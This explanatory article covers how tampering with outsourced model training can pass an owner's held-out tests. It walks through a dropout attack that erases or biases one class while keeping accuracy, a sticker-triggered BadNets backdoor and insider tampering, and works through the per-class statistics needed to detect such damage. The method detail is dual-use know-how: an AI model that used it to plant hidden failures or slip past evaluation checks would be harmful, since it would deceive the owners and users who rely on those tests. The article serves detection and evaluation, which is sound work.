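# Why testing on fresh data can miss a sabotaged training run

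## A model trained by someone else and the tests its owner runs

Training a machine-learning model means adjusting its internal numbers, over many passes through labelled examples, until its outputs match the labels. Many organisations leave this work to an outside trainer, such as a cloud provider with its own software and hardware. The model owner specifies the model and decides whether to use the trained version. The owner usually judges it with a held-out test, which uses labelled data that played no part in the training, and puts it into service if the scores look right. Security researchers have shown that a model can pass such a test and still fail badly on one category, one group or one kind of input because someone tampered with the training run.

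*Dropout Attacks* (Yuan, Oprea and Tan, 2023) opens with an invented case. Ana, a data scientist at a social media company, uses a cloud platform to train neural networks that block inappropriate images. She cannot see inside the platform, so she logs intermediate data, such as the arrays of numbers that enter and leave each core operation. She finds nothing in the logs that makes her doubt the training data or the operations. When the model comes back, she tests it on her own machine with new data, finds its accuracy, precision and recall acceptable, and deploys it. The next day, many inappropriate images appear on the site because the model has labelled them "benign".

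Ana is fictional, but in the experiments behind her story, one class's precision did fall steeply while overall accuracy held. Her position is ordinary. Jia and Wyllie (2025), in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, call it common practice to outsource training to cloud providers, and say these clients implicitly trust the server to follow their procedure. The main reason for outsourcing is cost. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, pointed out that training an image network could take weeks on many processors, which few businesses own. Two days before the 2017 paper deadline for NIPS, the field's largest conference, the price of an Amazon machine with 16 graphics processors rose to $144 an hour, the maximum possible. Some clients also buy expertise, as Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) observe in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine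 Learning Models*, and they depend on the provider for both the training procedure and the machines.

### Scoring a classifier

Ana's filter is a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes such as "benign" and "inappropriate". It consists of layers of simple units. Each unit combines the numbers from the previous layer, using weights that training adjusts, and passes the result on.

Developers usually divide their labelled examples into training, validation and test sets. They fit the weights on the training data, use the validation data to choose between versions, such as networks of different sizes or training lengths, and then score the chosen version on the test data. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recommends keeping the test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis. A developer who scores many models on the same test set and keeps the best one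 is partly selecting for luck, and that model's test error will understate its true error, sometimes substantially. An owner like Ana has another reason to keep her test set hidden, because an outside trainer who never sees her examples cannot fit the model to them.

The usual record of a test is a confusion matrix, a table that sets the true classes against the classes the model assigned. Suppose Ana tests her filter on 1,000 images and gets these counts, invented for illustration:

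| | Model's label: benign | Model's label: inappropriate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly benign | 880 | 20 | 900 |
| Truly inappropriate | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 910 | 90 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all test examples the model labels correctly, which here is 880 plus 70 out of 1,000, or 95%. The other measures describe one class at a time. For "inappropriate", class precision is the share of images labeled inappropriate that truly are, 70 of 90, or 78%. Class recall is the share of truly inappropriate images that the model caught, 70 of 100, or 70%. The false-positive rate is the share of all other images that the model wrongly labeled inappropriate, 20 of 900, or about 2%.

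For "benign", the same counts give a precision of 97%, a recall of 98% and a false-positive rate of 30%. The 30 inappropriate images that got through lower recall for the inappropriate class by 30 points, but lower precision for "benign" by only about three. If all 100 had got through, precision for "benign" would still be about 90% (880 of 980). In its guide for developers, Google warns of the same effect on accuracy, since a model that never predicts a class making up 1% of cases scores 99%.

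Yuan and colleagues do not say which class, if any, the precision and recall Ana found acceptable were for. The attack they say she encountered lowers the precision of a single class, so a separate figure for that class could have revealed it. The story is most plausible if she looked at averages over the classes, or if her test data had so few inappropriate images that even the precision for "benign" stayed high.

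### What training leaves to chance

Ana's logs did not show the sabotage because it lay in a step that ought to be random. Dropout is a training method that guards against overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples instead of learning patterns that carry over to new ones. At each training step, the program switches off randomly chosen units so that the network does not rely too much on any of them. The dropout rate r sets the share to switch off, and its default is 0.5 in the widely used software library PyTorch. The program multiplies the outputs of the remaining units by 1/(1 − r) to keep the expected total the same. At a rate of 0.5, a unit with output 3 passes on either 0 or 6, which average 3. The weights of the switched-off units do not change during that step. Once training ends, dropout stops and the full network makes the predictions.

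Someone auditing a dropout step can check that about the right share of units went to zero and that the rest have the right values. Ana's logs would pass both checks, because the attacker changed only which units went to zero. Yuan and colleagues argue that it is hard to call any one selection malicious when normal dropout could have made the same one.

Training programs make random choices with a generator that computes a long series of random-looking numbers from a starting number, the random seed. The same seed gives the same series, so anyone who knows it can in principle repeat the choices. A new seed changes the initial weights, the order of training examples and the dropout selections, so the finished model is slightly different too. Scores from honest runs of the same training job therefore vary around a typical value, which makes it hard for an owner to tell whether a slightly disappointing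 score is due to bad luck or damage.

### What a held-out test estimates

*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), a study of a standard collection of small images, gives the usual formal account. It posits a distribution D, the source of all labelled examples (x, y) of the kind in question. The owner would like to know how often the model f errs on examples from D. Nobody can compute this directly, because nobody has D, so the owner counts errors on n test examples from it:

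test error = (number of examples where f(x) ≠ y) / n

On a large test set, the measured error rate comes close to the true error rate, as long as the model does not depend on the test examples. With 95% accuracy on 1,000 images, the standard error is the square root of 0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000, about 0.7 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 93.6% to 96.4%. The 70% recall for "inappropriate" is based on only 100 images, so its interval is wider, from about 61% to 79%. Raschka (2018), in a review of evaluation methods, advises against relying on a single held-out set when there is little data.

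The owner's tests therefore estimate average performance on inputs drawn the same way as the test set. Each kind of input counts in proportion to how often it appears, so rare kinds barely affect the average. The estimate applies to actual use only if the inputs there resemble the test data. *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024) says that conventional learning theory assumes the inputs a model receives in deployment follow the same distribution as its training examples. Owners can seldom confirm this, since they usually lack a precise definition of the distribution. Ana's test images might come from last month's uploads, and next month's users may post different kinds of images.

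Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a bank that pays a fictional provider, Snoogle, to train a loan classifier. The bank can easily measure accuracy on held-out applications, so Snoogle would find it hard to lie about that number. But these random checks miss wrong decisions on particular applications that are rare in the data.

Gu and colleagues wrote the owner's decision down as a rule. The owner sends the outside trainer a description of the network F, including its number of layers and their sizes, and receives trained weights Θ′. The owner then measures the accuracy A of the result on a private set of labelled examples. Gu and colleagues call it a validation set, though it does the work of a test set. The owner accepts the model only if

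A(F with weights Θ′, held-out data) ≥ a*

where a* is a target accuracy. It can come from the owner's knowledge of the field or requirements, from the score of a simpler model the owner trained in-house, or from a service agreement with the trainer. Each of these sets a floor. An owner who wants to detect modest damage needs something else, the score an honest run of the same job would have reached, and an owner who outsourced for want of computing power is poorly placed to find that out. Ana's version of the rule is stricter, since it also covers precision and recall, but it too compares a few summary figures with what she considers acceptable.

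### Who can corrupt a run

In a sabotaged run, someone has altered the data, the computation or the random choices to make the model worse in some respect. Yuan and colleagues name possible attackers such as malicious cloud providers, rogue employees of those providers and hackers who get into the software supply chain.

A provider's most obvious motive is money. *VeriML* (2019), a proposal for verifying cloud training, assumes a server that cheats only when cheating is profitable, for example by cutting back on training to save computation and storage. That would make the model worse in general rather than target a particular class. Rivalry could also be a motive. Yuan and colleagues cite a startup that sued Tencent Cloud in 2019, accusing it of downgrading the performance of the startup's model. Tencent Cloud denied a technical attack.

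The best-known allegation against an insider comes from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In October 2024 it confirmed that it had dismissed an intern who allegedly "maliciously interfered" with its own model training, as Fortune (2024) reported. It then sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), the company says he tampered with the training in June and July of that year because he was unhappy with how it allocated resources, and that only a research project was affected. Insurance Journal (2024) describes the alleged method as code manipulation. These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, but they show that an owner who trains in-house also has to trust the people with access to the code.

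Compromised packages have reached training software more than once. In December 2022 someone planted a malicious program in torchtriton, a component that came with test versions of PyTorch, and PyTorch (2022) told users who had installed it over a five-day period to remove it. GitLab's *CVE-2026-44484* (2026) records that the maintainers of PyTorch Lightning, a framework for training models, warned in April 2026 of malicious code in released versions of their package. MITRE's *CVE-2026-44484* (2026) lists the affected versions as 2.6.2 and 2.6.3. The Lightning code appeared to steal login credentials rather than sabotage training. These incidents show that outsiders can get code onto the machines used for training. The evidence that a model can pass its owner's tests and still fail on a chosen class comes from experiments.

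Those experiments assume attackers of very different strengths. The attacker in *Dropout Attacks* can only choose which units to drop. Gu and colleagues' attacker can change anything, even set the weights by hand, as long as the network has the layout the owner asked for and meets the target accuracy. *Training Witnesses* (2026), a recent design for verifying training, also gives the untrusted trainer full control of the training script, data pipeline, memory and storage. Damage by a weak attacker is the more worrying finding, because fewer safeguards would prevent it.

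Yuan and colleagues note that a corrupted dropout implementation is enough to produce the effect, even if whoever runs the server means no harm. A programming mistake that made dropout favour some units or examples could do similar damage without any attacker. The owner could seldom tell from test results alone whether the cause was sabotage or a mistake, and the distinction makes little difference to the decision whether to deploy the model.

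### Three ways a bad model can pass

Yuan and colleagues concede that a perfect statistical analysis would expose every attack on training, because every attack changes the model's behaviour somewhere. That analysis would need an ideal test set and the true value of every metric, which no owner has. The tests owners do have can miss a failure because it is averaged away, because it lies within normal variation, or because the test data never triggers it.

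An average score can hide a failure that is present in the test results. If an image filter makes 50 errors on 1,000 test images, its accuracy is 95% whether the errors are spread evenly over the classes or all fall on the 100 inappropriate images. In the second case, the filter misses half the images it is meant to catch. The owner can find such failures in the existing results by breaking the score down by class or by subgroup, meaning a set of examples that share a feature the labels do not record.

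An owner may see a failure in the test results and still mistake it for normal variation between training runs. If honest runs of the same job differ by a point or two in accuracy, a one-point drop doesn't prove that anything is wrong. The same applies to the precision or recall of a single class, though the normal range may be different. In their subtlest attack, Yuan and colleagues explicitly aimed to keep the change in accuracy within the variation that initial weights and data order normally cause. To judge such a drop, the owner needs a reference run, which is a trusted training run to compare with the delivered model. Several are better, since a single run doesn't show how much results vary.

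Neither a finer breakdown nor more reference runs will help if the test data contain nothing that provokes the failure. Gu and colleagues give the example of a classifier that reads most street signs correctly but identifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign when it has a particular sticker on it. This hidden behaviour is called a backdoor, and the sticker is its trigger. Even a feature that occurs naturally can be too rare to show up in a test. If one image in 10,000 has it, a random test set of 1,000 images has about a 90% chance of containing none, and a set of 10,000 still has more than a one-in-three chance. A sticker that only the attacker knows about may not appear in the owner's data, however many ordinary street scenes the owner collects.

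## How far one class can fall before the averages move

An owner can use simple arithmetic, without training a model, to work out how far results on one class can fall before the average noticeably changes. The answer depends on the number of classes, how common each one is and how many test examples the owner has of each.

### One number under several names

Evaluation software usually summarizes the per-class scores as averages. A macro average is the mean of the per-class scores. A micro average is a single score computed from the pooled counts of all classes.

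Suppose each test example has one true class and the model assigns it exactly one. Every correct label is then a hit for some class. Every wrong label counts twice, as a false positive for the class the model chose and as a miss for the class it should have chosen. False positives and misses therefore have the same total, and on n test examples

micro precision = hits / (hits + false positives) = hits / n

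micro recall = hits / (hits + misses) = hits / n

Micro-averaged precision and recall both equal accuracy, and so does the micro F1 score, since F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (2020) derives this step by step. On Ana's 1,000 images there were 950 hits, 50 false positives and 50 misses over the two classes, so all of these scores are 95%.

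Micro precision and micro recall can differ when an image can carry several labels at once. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026) gives an example with 3 hits, 2 false positives and 3 misses, where micro precision is 60% and micro recall is 50%. The two can also differ if the software scores only one of two classes, as many programs do for yes-or-no tasks.

Macro recall can also equal accuracy. Prati and Johari explain that a micro average is a weighted mean of the per-class scores, with each class weighted by the denominator of its score. For recall, the denominator is the number of test examples in the class. On a balanced test set, where every class has the same number of examples, the weights are equal and macro recall equals accuracy. Many programs also offer a recall weighted by class size, which equals accuracy on any test set. Macro precision remains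 a separate figure even on balanced data, because its denominators are the number of times the model chose each class.

On a balanced test set, accuracy, micro precision, micro recall and macro recall are all the same number, so an owner who finds all four acceptable has made only one check. On unbalanced data, macro recall adds information. In a three-class example from *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026), the micro scores are 80.0% but macro recall is 74.4%, because one class has a recall of only 50%. The lower average is a warning, but the owner still has to check each class separately to find the one at fault.

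### A sabotaged class in counts

Yuan and colleagues provide a real case in their experiments on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs in 100 classes, with 100 test images per class. They trained a network on it normally, and then again with dropout manipulated so that the network would choose "apple" too often. The table gives their percentages and approximate counts calculated from them.

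| | Honest | Sabotaged |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all classes | 60.9% | 61.2% |
| Recall for apples | 80.2% | 98.0% |
| Precision for apples | 81.7% | 47.1% |
| Apples labelled "apple" | 80 | 98 |
| Other images labelled "apple" | 18 | 110 |
| False-positive rate for apples | 0.18% | 1.1% |

The test set has 100 apples, so the honest model's recall of 80.2% means it labels about 80 of them correctly. Those 80 are 81.7% of the images it labels "apple", so it applies that label to about 98 images, of which 18 are false positives. The sabotaged model labels 208 images "apple", of which about 98 are correct and 110 are false positives. The honest model's percentages are averages over five runs. The sabotaged model's percentages come from a single run that the researchers chose because its accuracy held up best, as an attacker could also do.

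Precision for apples fell by 34.6 points, but apples are one class in 100, so macro precision fell by only about 0.35 points. The rise in recall for apples added about 0.18 points to macro recall, which equals accuracy here because the test set is balanced. F1 for apples fell from about 81% to 64%, which lowered macro F1 by about 0.17 points.

The sabotaged model also labels 92 more images of other things as apples. If the honest model had labelled all of them correctly, accuracy would have fallen by 0.92 points, or 0.74 after subtracting the gain on apples. But accuracy rose by 0.3 points. The honest model already mislabels about 39% of the test images, and accuracy doesn't fall when the sabotaged model labels one of those images as an apple instead.

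Changes this small are also within the error of the test. An accuracy of 61% on 10,000 images has a 95% interval of plus or minus one point, calculated the same way as the interval for Ana's accuracy. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this kind of interval for evaluations of language models. The intervals for the precision of one class are wider because precision counts only the images the model assigned to that class. Precision is 82% plus or minus 8 points for the honest model and 47% plus or minus 7 for the sabotaged one, but the difference is still more than six times its standard error.

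A table of per-class scores beside an honest baseline would therefore have shown this drop. The baseline matters because even honest models are much better at some classes than others, so a precision of 47% may not look suspicious in a model with 61% accuracy. In the researchers' honest runs on CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten classes, precision was 92.0% for one class and 68.5% for another.

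The simple interval becomes unreliable with few examples. For a recall of 98 out of 100, it runs from 95.3% to 100.7%, although recall can't exceed 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) ran simulations for *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* in which nominal 95% intervals of this kind contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 examples. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, a formula that stays between 0 and 100%. The Wilson interval is 93.0% to 99.4% for the recall, and 73% to 88% and 40% to 54% for the two precisions, so the conclusion about apples still holds. They also warn against relying on the size of a whole benchmark when the results concern its separate parts. The same applies to classes, since a test set of 10,000 images has only 100 apples.

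All these intervals assume independent examples. If Ana's test set has 50 frames from one video, a filter that misses one frame will probably miss the others, so the 50 frames provide little more information than one would. Baygin and colleagues likewise point out that 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people are still only 30 independent cases for predicting how a model will do on new people. In Miller's data, allowing for groups of related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test.

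### When a class disappears

Sabotage can also make a model stop predicting a class altogether. Overall accuracy is the sum, over all classes, of each class's share of the test set multiplied by its recall. If the recall of one class falls to zero and nothing else changes, then

accuracy lost = the class's share × its former recall

When a model fails on one class, its overall accuracy can never fall by more than that class's share of the test data. If there are ten equally common classes and recall on one of them falls from 80% to zero, overall accuracy drops by 8 points, which is hard to miss. With 100 classes the drop is 0.8 points, and with 1,000 it is 0.08.

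Yuan and colleagues also ran a version of their attack that makes a model almost never predict the target class, so the formula can be tested against their results. The calculation for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, is based on zeros making up a tenth of the test set.

| Test data | Classes | Recall of target class, before and after | Calculated loss of accuracy | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
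| MNIST | 10 | 98.9% to 0.5% | 9.8 points | 9.4 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 84.5% to 0% | 8.5 points | 8.4 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 80.2% to 0% | 0.8 points | 1.2 points |

The formula comes close in all three cases, but it leaves out changes in the other classes and normal variation between runs. Some images that the model used to assign wrongly to the lost class may now get their correct label, which would offset part of the drop. If Ana's filter labelled everything "benign", it would miss the 70 images it now catches correctly but also stop flagging 20 harmless ones, so accuracy would fall by 5 points instead of 7.

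Macro recall counts every class equally, so it falls when a class is lost, however rare that class is. For Ana's filter it would fall from 84% to 50%, while accuracy would fall only from 95% to 90%. Macro recall detects a lost class well when there are two classes, but with 100 classes it would fall by less than a point, about as much as the sampling error on 10,000 images.

### Precision and how common a class is

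Even an accurate per-class precision from a test set can mislead the owner about actual use, because precision depends on how common the class is. If a class makes up a share s of the inputs, and the model has recall R and false-positive rate F for it, then

precision = sR / (sR + (1 − s)F)

Apples make up 1% of the CIFAR-100 test images. Suppose they make up only 0.1% of the images the models classify in deployment, and each model keeps its test-set recall and false-positive rate. Out of 100,000 images, 100 are apples. The honest model correctly labels 80 of them and wrongly labels about 182 other images "apple", so its precision is about 31%. The sabotaged model correctly labels 98 and wrongly labels about 1,110 other images "apple", so its precision is 8%.

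| Apples as share of inputs | Precision, honest | Precision, sabotaged |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.8% | 98.9% |
| 10% | 98.0% | 90.7% |
| 1% | 81.7% | 47.1% |
| 0.1% | 31% | 8% |

As the first row shows, a test set of half apples and half other images would measure recall well, but the precision of the two models would differ by less than a point. An owner who adds extra examples of a rare class to a test set should therefore recalculate precision for the share of that class expected in use.

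Recall and the false-positive rate carry over better than precision from one mix of classes to another. Recall is calculated only from images of apples, and the false-positive rate only from images of other things, so adding more apples to the test set changes neither, apart from chance. Precision is calculated from the images the model labelled "apple", and the make-up of that group changes with the mix. Prati and Johari call measures that do not depend on class frequency "skew-invariant", and show that in their framework these are the measures that depend only on recall and specificity (one minus the false-positive rate).

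This holds only while the images within each group stay similar. If next month's apples are green and the test apples were red, recall may change too. The false-positive rate for apples is an average over 99 other classes. If many of the 110 false positives were pears, the rate would be much higher than 1.1% on a site with mostly fruit pictures.

In Ana's table, precision for "benign", the label that failed, barely moved because most uploads are benign. If 1% of uploads are inappropriate, letting through 90% of them instead of 30% lowers precision only from 99.7% to 99.1%. But the false-positive rate for "benign", which is the share of inappropriate images that reach the site, triples.

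### How many examples a comparison needs

The drop in precision for apples was large enough to stand out with 100 test images per class. Smaller drops need more. The number depends on the significance level, which is the risk of a false alarm the owner accepts, and on power, which is the chance of detecting a real drop of a given size. To compare a recall of p in a reference model with q in the delivered model, each tested on its own set of examples, a standard formula for the number of class examples per model is

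n = [a√(2m(1 − m)) + b√(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q))]² / (p − q)²

where m is the mean of p and q. At the usual 5% significance level a is 1.96, and for 80% power b is 0.84. Detecting a drop from 80% to 70% then takes about 290 examples of the class per model. If the owner compares the delivered model with a fixed standard of 80%, such as a figure in a contract, about 140 are enough.

An owner who checks every class needs more test examples. Checking precision and recall for 100 classes takes 200 comparisons, and at the 5% level an unsabotaged model would set off about ten false alarms. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. For 200 comparisons, *a* rises to 3.66 and the required number to about 760 per class. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, finds that correcting for 40 comparisons on a public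 leaderboard of language models multiplies the required number by about 2.1. An owner can avoid most of this increase by deciding before the test which classes matter most. If Ana names one score in advance, she makes only one comparison and needs no correction.

If a test set has 100 examples per class, as CIFAR-100 does, an owner can expect to detect a drop from 80% recall only when it reaches about 18 points in a single comparison, or about 30 points after correcting for 200 comparisons. An attacker who lowers one class's recall by 10 points would probably go unnoticed even if the owner checked every class.

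A test set large enough for an overall score can be far too small to measure recall on one class. In a worked example, Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference between two models takes about 970 questions, and suggests that new evaluations have at least 1,000. A test set of 1,000 images split evenly among 100 classes would have ten per class. If a class makes up 1% of uploads, finding 760 examples of it would require labelling about 76,000 random images. To measure recall, the owner can instead gather examples of the class separately, provided they resemble the ones the model receives in use.

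The owner can also save examples by giving both models the same ones. McNemar's test, the standard method for such paired results, uses only the examples that exactly one of the models gets right. Images that both models get right, or both get wrong, say nothing about which is better. If the two are equally good, each should win about half of the disagreements. For a drop of size D, where d is the share of examples on which exactly one model is right, the required number is roughly

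n = (a + b)² × (d − D²) / D²

If two models with recalls of 80% and 70% made their errors independently, exactly one of them would be right on 38% of the examples, and the formula would again give about 290. But models tend to get the same images wrong. If they disagree on only 20% of the examples, with just the reference right on 15% and just the delivered model right on 5%, about 150 examples are enough, or about 385 with the correction for 200 comparisons.

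Across 40 comparisons among five language models, Kotawala found that the paired test always needed fewer questions, by a median factor of 2.15. Two image classifiers with the same design and training data might agree more than those models did, but sabotage could make them agree less, so the owner has to measure the disagreement.

*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, a 2026 audit of a collection of scanned documents, compares how the same classifiers perform on the same documents when given different instructions. It describes an unpaired test for this design as both invalid and less powerful than a paired one. The comparison could detect differences as small as about 0.35 percentage points with 38,377 documents, but only differences of 1.2 to 2.4 points with 1,001. Owners who don't want to program the statistics themselves can use *evalci* (2026), a free library that calculates Wilson intervals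 and McNemar's test.

McNemar's test works for recall because both models are tested on the same apple images. It does not apply directly to precision, because the two models label different sets of images "apple". The owner can instead compare false positives on the 9,900 images that are not apples. The honest model made about 18 and the sabotaged one about 110. However many of these errors the models share, the difference is at least eight standard errors, which makes it even clearer than the difference in precision.

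Related examples can cancel any reduction in the number of test examples needed. When Kotawala took into account that the test questions came from 14 subjects, the number of questions needed to tell one pair of models apart rose from 432 to 13,621, because most of the difference between the models was in a few subjects. An owner whose test images come from a handful of users or cameras could face the same problem.

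### What a clean result rules out

An owner may test for a particular failure and never see it. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of about 3/n, known as the rule of three. A filter that catches all 100 inappropriate images in a test could still miss up to about 3% of them in use. The exact calculation in *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, requires 29, 299 and 2,995 trials without a failure to put the rate below 10%, 1% and 0.1%. A rate just below 0.1% would still mean nearly 1,000 failures a day on a site that handles a million images a day. The limit also holds only if the test inputs are of the same kind as those in actual use.

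The rarer a failure is, the less a clean test result tells an evaluator. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this for tests that try to provoke harmful output from language models. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model fails at a certain rate or at half that rate, and sees no failures in 520 trials. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, this result reduces the odds of the higher rate relative to the lower by a factor of about 14. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, the factor is only 1.3, and the evaluator has learned almost nothing. The same arithmetic applies to an image filter.

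Direct testing is impractical for very rare failures. To see ten cases of a failure that happens once in 100,000 trials, a tester needs about a million trials on average. Several recent methods need fewer trials because they first make the failure common. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, study language models whose developers have trained them further to suppress some unwanted behaviour, such as writing insecure code. They shift the model's output probabilities back toward their values before that training, until the failure appears often enough to count. From the counted failures and their probabilities, they estimate the failure rate of the model before this shift. With up to about 1,000 labelled outputs, they could estimate rates down to about 1 in 100,000, and 37 of their 41 estimates were within a factor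 of three of the directly measured rate.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) also samples from an altered language model in which the failure is more common, then reweights the results to match the original. *SCARCE* (2026), which addresses image misclassification among other problems, builds on a method that splits a tiny probability into a chain of larger ones. For example, a one-in-a-million event can be the last of six steps that each have a one-in-ten chance. Such estimates are hard to check because they are meant to replace direct measurement. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes scoring them by the consequences of their errors, because an estimate that is too low can miss a real failure and one that is too high can waste effort on a false alarm.

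An owner like Ana may not be able to use these methods. Reichherzer and colleagues need the model from both before and after the training that suppressed the failure, and a rule that recognises the failure when it occurs. Someone who receives only the finished model from an outside trainer usually has no earlier version to compare it with, and may not know which failure to look for.

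## Experiments that tamper with training from the inside

Unlike an owner such as Ana, experimenters can train a network honestly, train it again with a known interference, and see which test scores show the damage. Yuan and colleagues did this with the dropout attack on which Ana's story is based. Other researchers have interfered with the order of the training data, the timing of the computation and the computation itself.

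In the dropout study, Yuan and colleagues trained a small four-layer network on the MNIST digits, a modest image network on CIFAR-10, and a version of VGG16, a design with 16 layers of weights, on CIFAR-100. For the main results, they trained each network five times without an attack and five times under each attack, then scored the models on separate test data.

### An attacker who only chooses which units to drop

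The attacker in these experiments controls only which units are dropped. Ana's logs therefore looked valid, and any single selection in them could have occurred by chance. To damage the model's performance on a particular class, the attacker also needs to know the correct label of each training example, as a cloud provider or one of its employees might.

Chance becomes a less plausible explanation for a suspicious dropout pattern as it continues over more steps. A unit that should be off half the time has about a one-in-a-million chance of being off 20 times in a row. Some of the attacks below keep the same units off for almost the whole run, so counting how often each unit is dropped would expose them. Yuan and colleagues consider such tracing too resource-intensive because it requires recording every dropped unit at every dropout step.

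A biased choice of units does not always do much harm. In a trial run, Yuan and colleagues always dropped the first half of the examples in each batch (the small group processed in one training step). The CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 79.4%, a loss that further training could quickly recover. To do serious damage, the attacker has to choose units according to what they contribute.

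### What each kind of damage does to the scores

Yuan and colleagues produced three kinds of damage: general sabotage, the loss of one class, and a bias towards one class. The table shows the effect on overall accuracy. The first three columns of results show averages over five runs, and the last shows the run Yuan and colleagues selected from five.

| Test data | Honest | General sabotage | One class lost | Bias towards one class |
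|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.4% | 12.1% | 88.0% | 97.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.8% | 10.5% | 74.4% | 81.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.9% | 1.0% | 59.7% | 61.2% |

For general sabotage, the attacker drops the units with the strongest outputs. Yuan and colleagues believe these units carry most of the information that separates one class from another. A unit does not learn while it is dropped, so the network learns less from its most useful signals. Accuracy fell to about the level of random guessing on all three datasets.

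Any held-out test would catch this. The owner could notice the problem during training, because the validation error never fell from one epoch (a full pass through the training data) to the next. The attack can waste the owner's time and money, and Yuan and colleagues suggest that a provider might use it to increase the owner's bill. But an owner who tests the model would not deploy it. The damage also depends on the owner's settings, since networks with a lower dropout rate recovered much of their accuracy.

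To stop a network from recognizing one class, the attacker uses up the dropout allowance on examples of that class. The network then learns almost nothing from them but learns the other classes more or less normally. This attack cut recall to almost nothing for zeros in MNIST, planes in CIFAR-10 and apples in CIFAR-100. Yuan and colleagues report similar results for attacks on other classes.

The owner would have seen from overall accuracy that something was wrong on the two datasets with ten classes, but might not have on CIFAR-100. The best of the five honest CIFAR-100 runs reached 61.9%, a point above the honest average, so a loss of 1.2 points could be mistaken for an unlucky run.

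Measuring recall for each class would have revealed the lost class with very little data. If a model normally recognises 80% of apples and its errors are independent, the chance that it misses ten apples out of ten is about one in ten million. The owner could even detect the loss without labels, because a model that never answers "apple" on thousands of varied images, some of which surely show apples, has lost the class.

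Class precision can be badly misleading. One of the five sabotaged MNIST models never labelled anything as a zero, so its precision for zeros was undefined. Three others were right every time they labelled an image as a zero, and the last was right 93.3% of the time. An owner who looked only at precision for zeros could therefore have seen a perfect score from a model that had almost completely lost the ability to recognise them.

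### Tilting a model towards one class

In the subtler attack that Ana encountered, the attacker keeps a small group of units near the network's output switched off for almost all of the training, and switches them on only for a handful of examples from the target class. The rest of the network learns from the other examples as usual.

The final layer of a classifier adds up weighted contributions from its units to give each class a score, and the model picks the class with the highest score. In normal training, a unit that adds too much to the apple score is corrected whenever the model trains on a pear or a tomato. The separated units never get that correction, so in the finished model they add a little to the apple score of every image.

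Suppose an untampered network gives a photograph of a pear 5.0 points for "pear" and 4.6 for "apple" (invented numbers). If the separated units add 0.6 to the apple score, the label changes to "apple". A photograph of a bus, with an apple score near zero, keeps its correct label. Most photographs of apples that the untampered network narrowly mislabeled now get the right label. Recall for apples therefore rises while precision falls, and both changes appear in the results.

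| Test data | Target class | Accuracy | Class precision | Class recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | zero | 97.4% to 97.2% | 97.9% to 95.6% | 98.9% to 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | plane | 82.8% to 81.3% | 84.6% to 65.1% | 84.5% to 95.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | apple | 60.9% to 61.2% | 81.7% to 47.1% | 80.2% to 98.0% |

An owner who checked only recall for the target class would have seen an improvement on all three datasets. Precision for that class, compared with an honest baseline, would have exposed the attack on both CIFAR datasets, as would a count of how often the model used each label. The CIFAR-10 test set contains 1,000 planes, and the percentages imply that the honest model used the label "plane" about 1,000 times and the sabotaged model about 1,460 times. On CIFAR-100, the number of images the model labelled "apple" roughly doubled.

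The attacker can also reverse the method by training the separated units only on the other classes. The network then tends to avoid the target class, so recall for that class falls and precision rises. Yuan and colleagues say that on CIFAR-10 this cut the recall of planes by 50% with only a small change in accuracy. Planes are a tenth of the test images, so unless the model did better on the other classes, losing half of the planes it used to recognise would lower accuracy by about 4 points, which an owner with a good baseline might well notice.

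### How well the subtle attack hides

The sabotaged CIFAR-100 model appears to lose no accuracy partly because a hand-picked attacked run is compared with the average of honest runs. Its 61.2% accuracy is 0.3 points above that average but 0.7 points below the best honest run, which scored 61.9%. A 0.7-point loss would still be hard to notice, so the result holds under the fairer comparison.

A cloud provider can realistically train several times and keep the best result, because it has the machines and can pay for the extra runs. This is much less realistic for an attacker who has slipped a corrupted dropout package into the owner's software. That attacker normally has to accept the result of a single run and may never see its scores.

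Such an attacker may not have the labels either. For this case, Yuan and colleagues tried a version that groups similar training examples and attacks one group without knowing what it contains. They ran it 12 times on CIFAR-10, once for each epoch of training. The attacker can't choose which class to attack with this version, and the damage was rarely subtle.

| Accuracy lost | Number of runs | Fall in precision of the group's most common class |
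|---|---|---|
| 1.3 to 1.6 points | 4 | 3.0 to 8.5 points |
| 3.6 points | 1 | 17.8 points |
| 4.1 to 9.4 points | 7 | 26.6 to 46.6 points in six runs |

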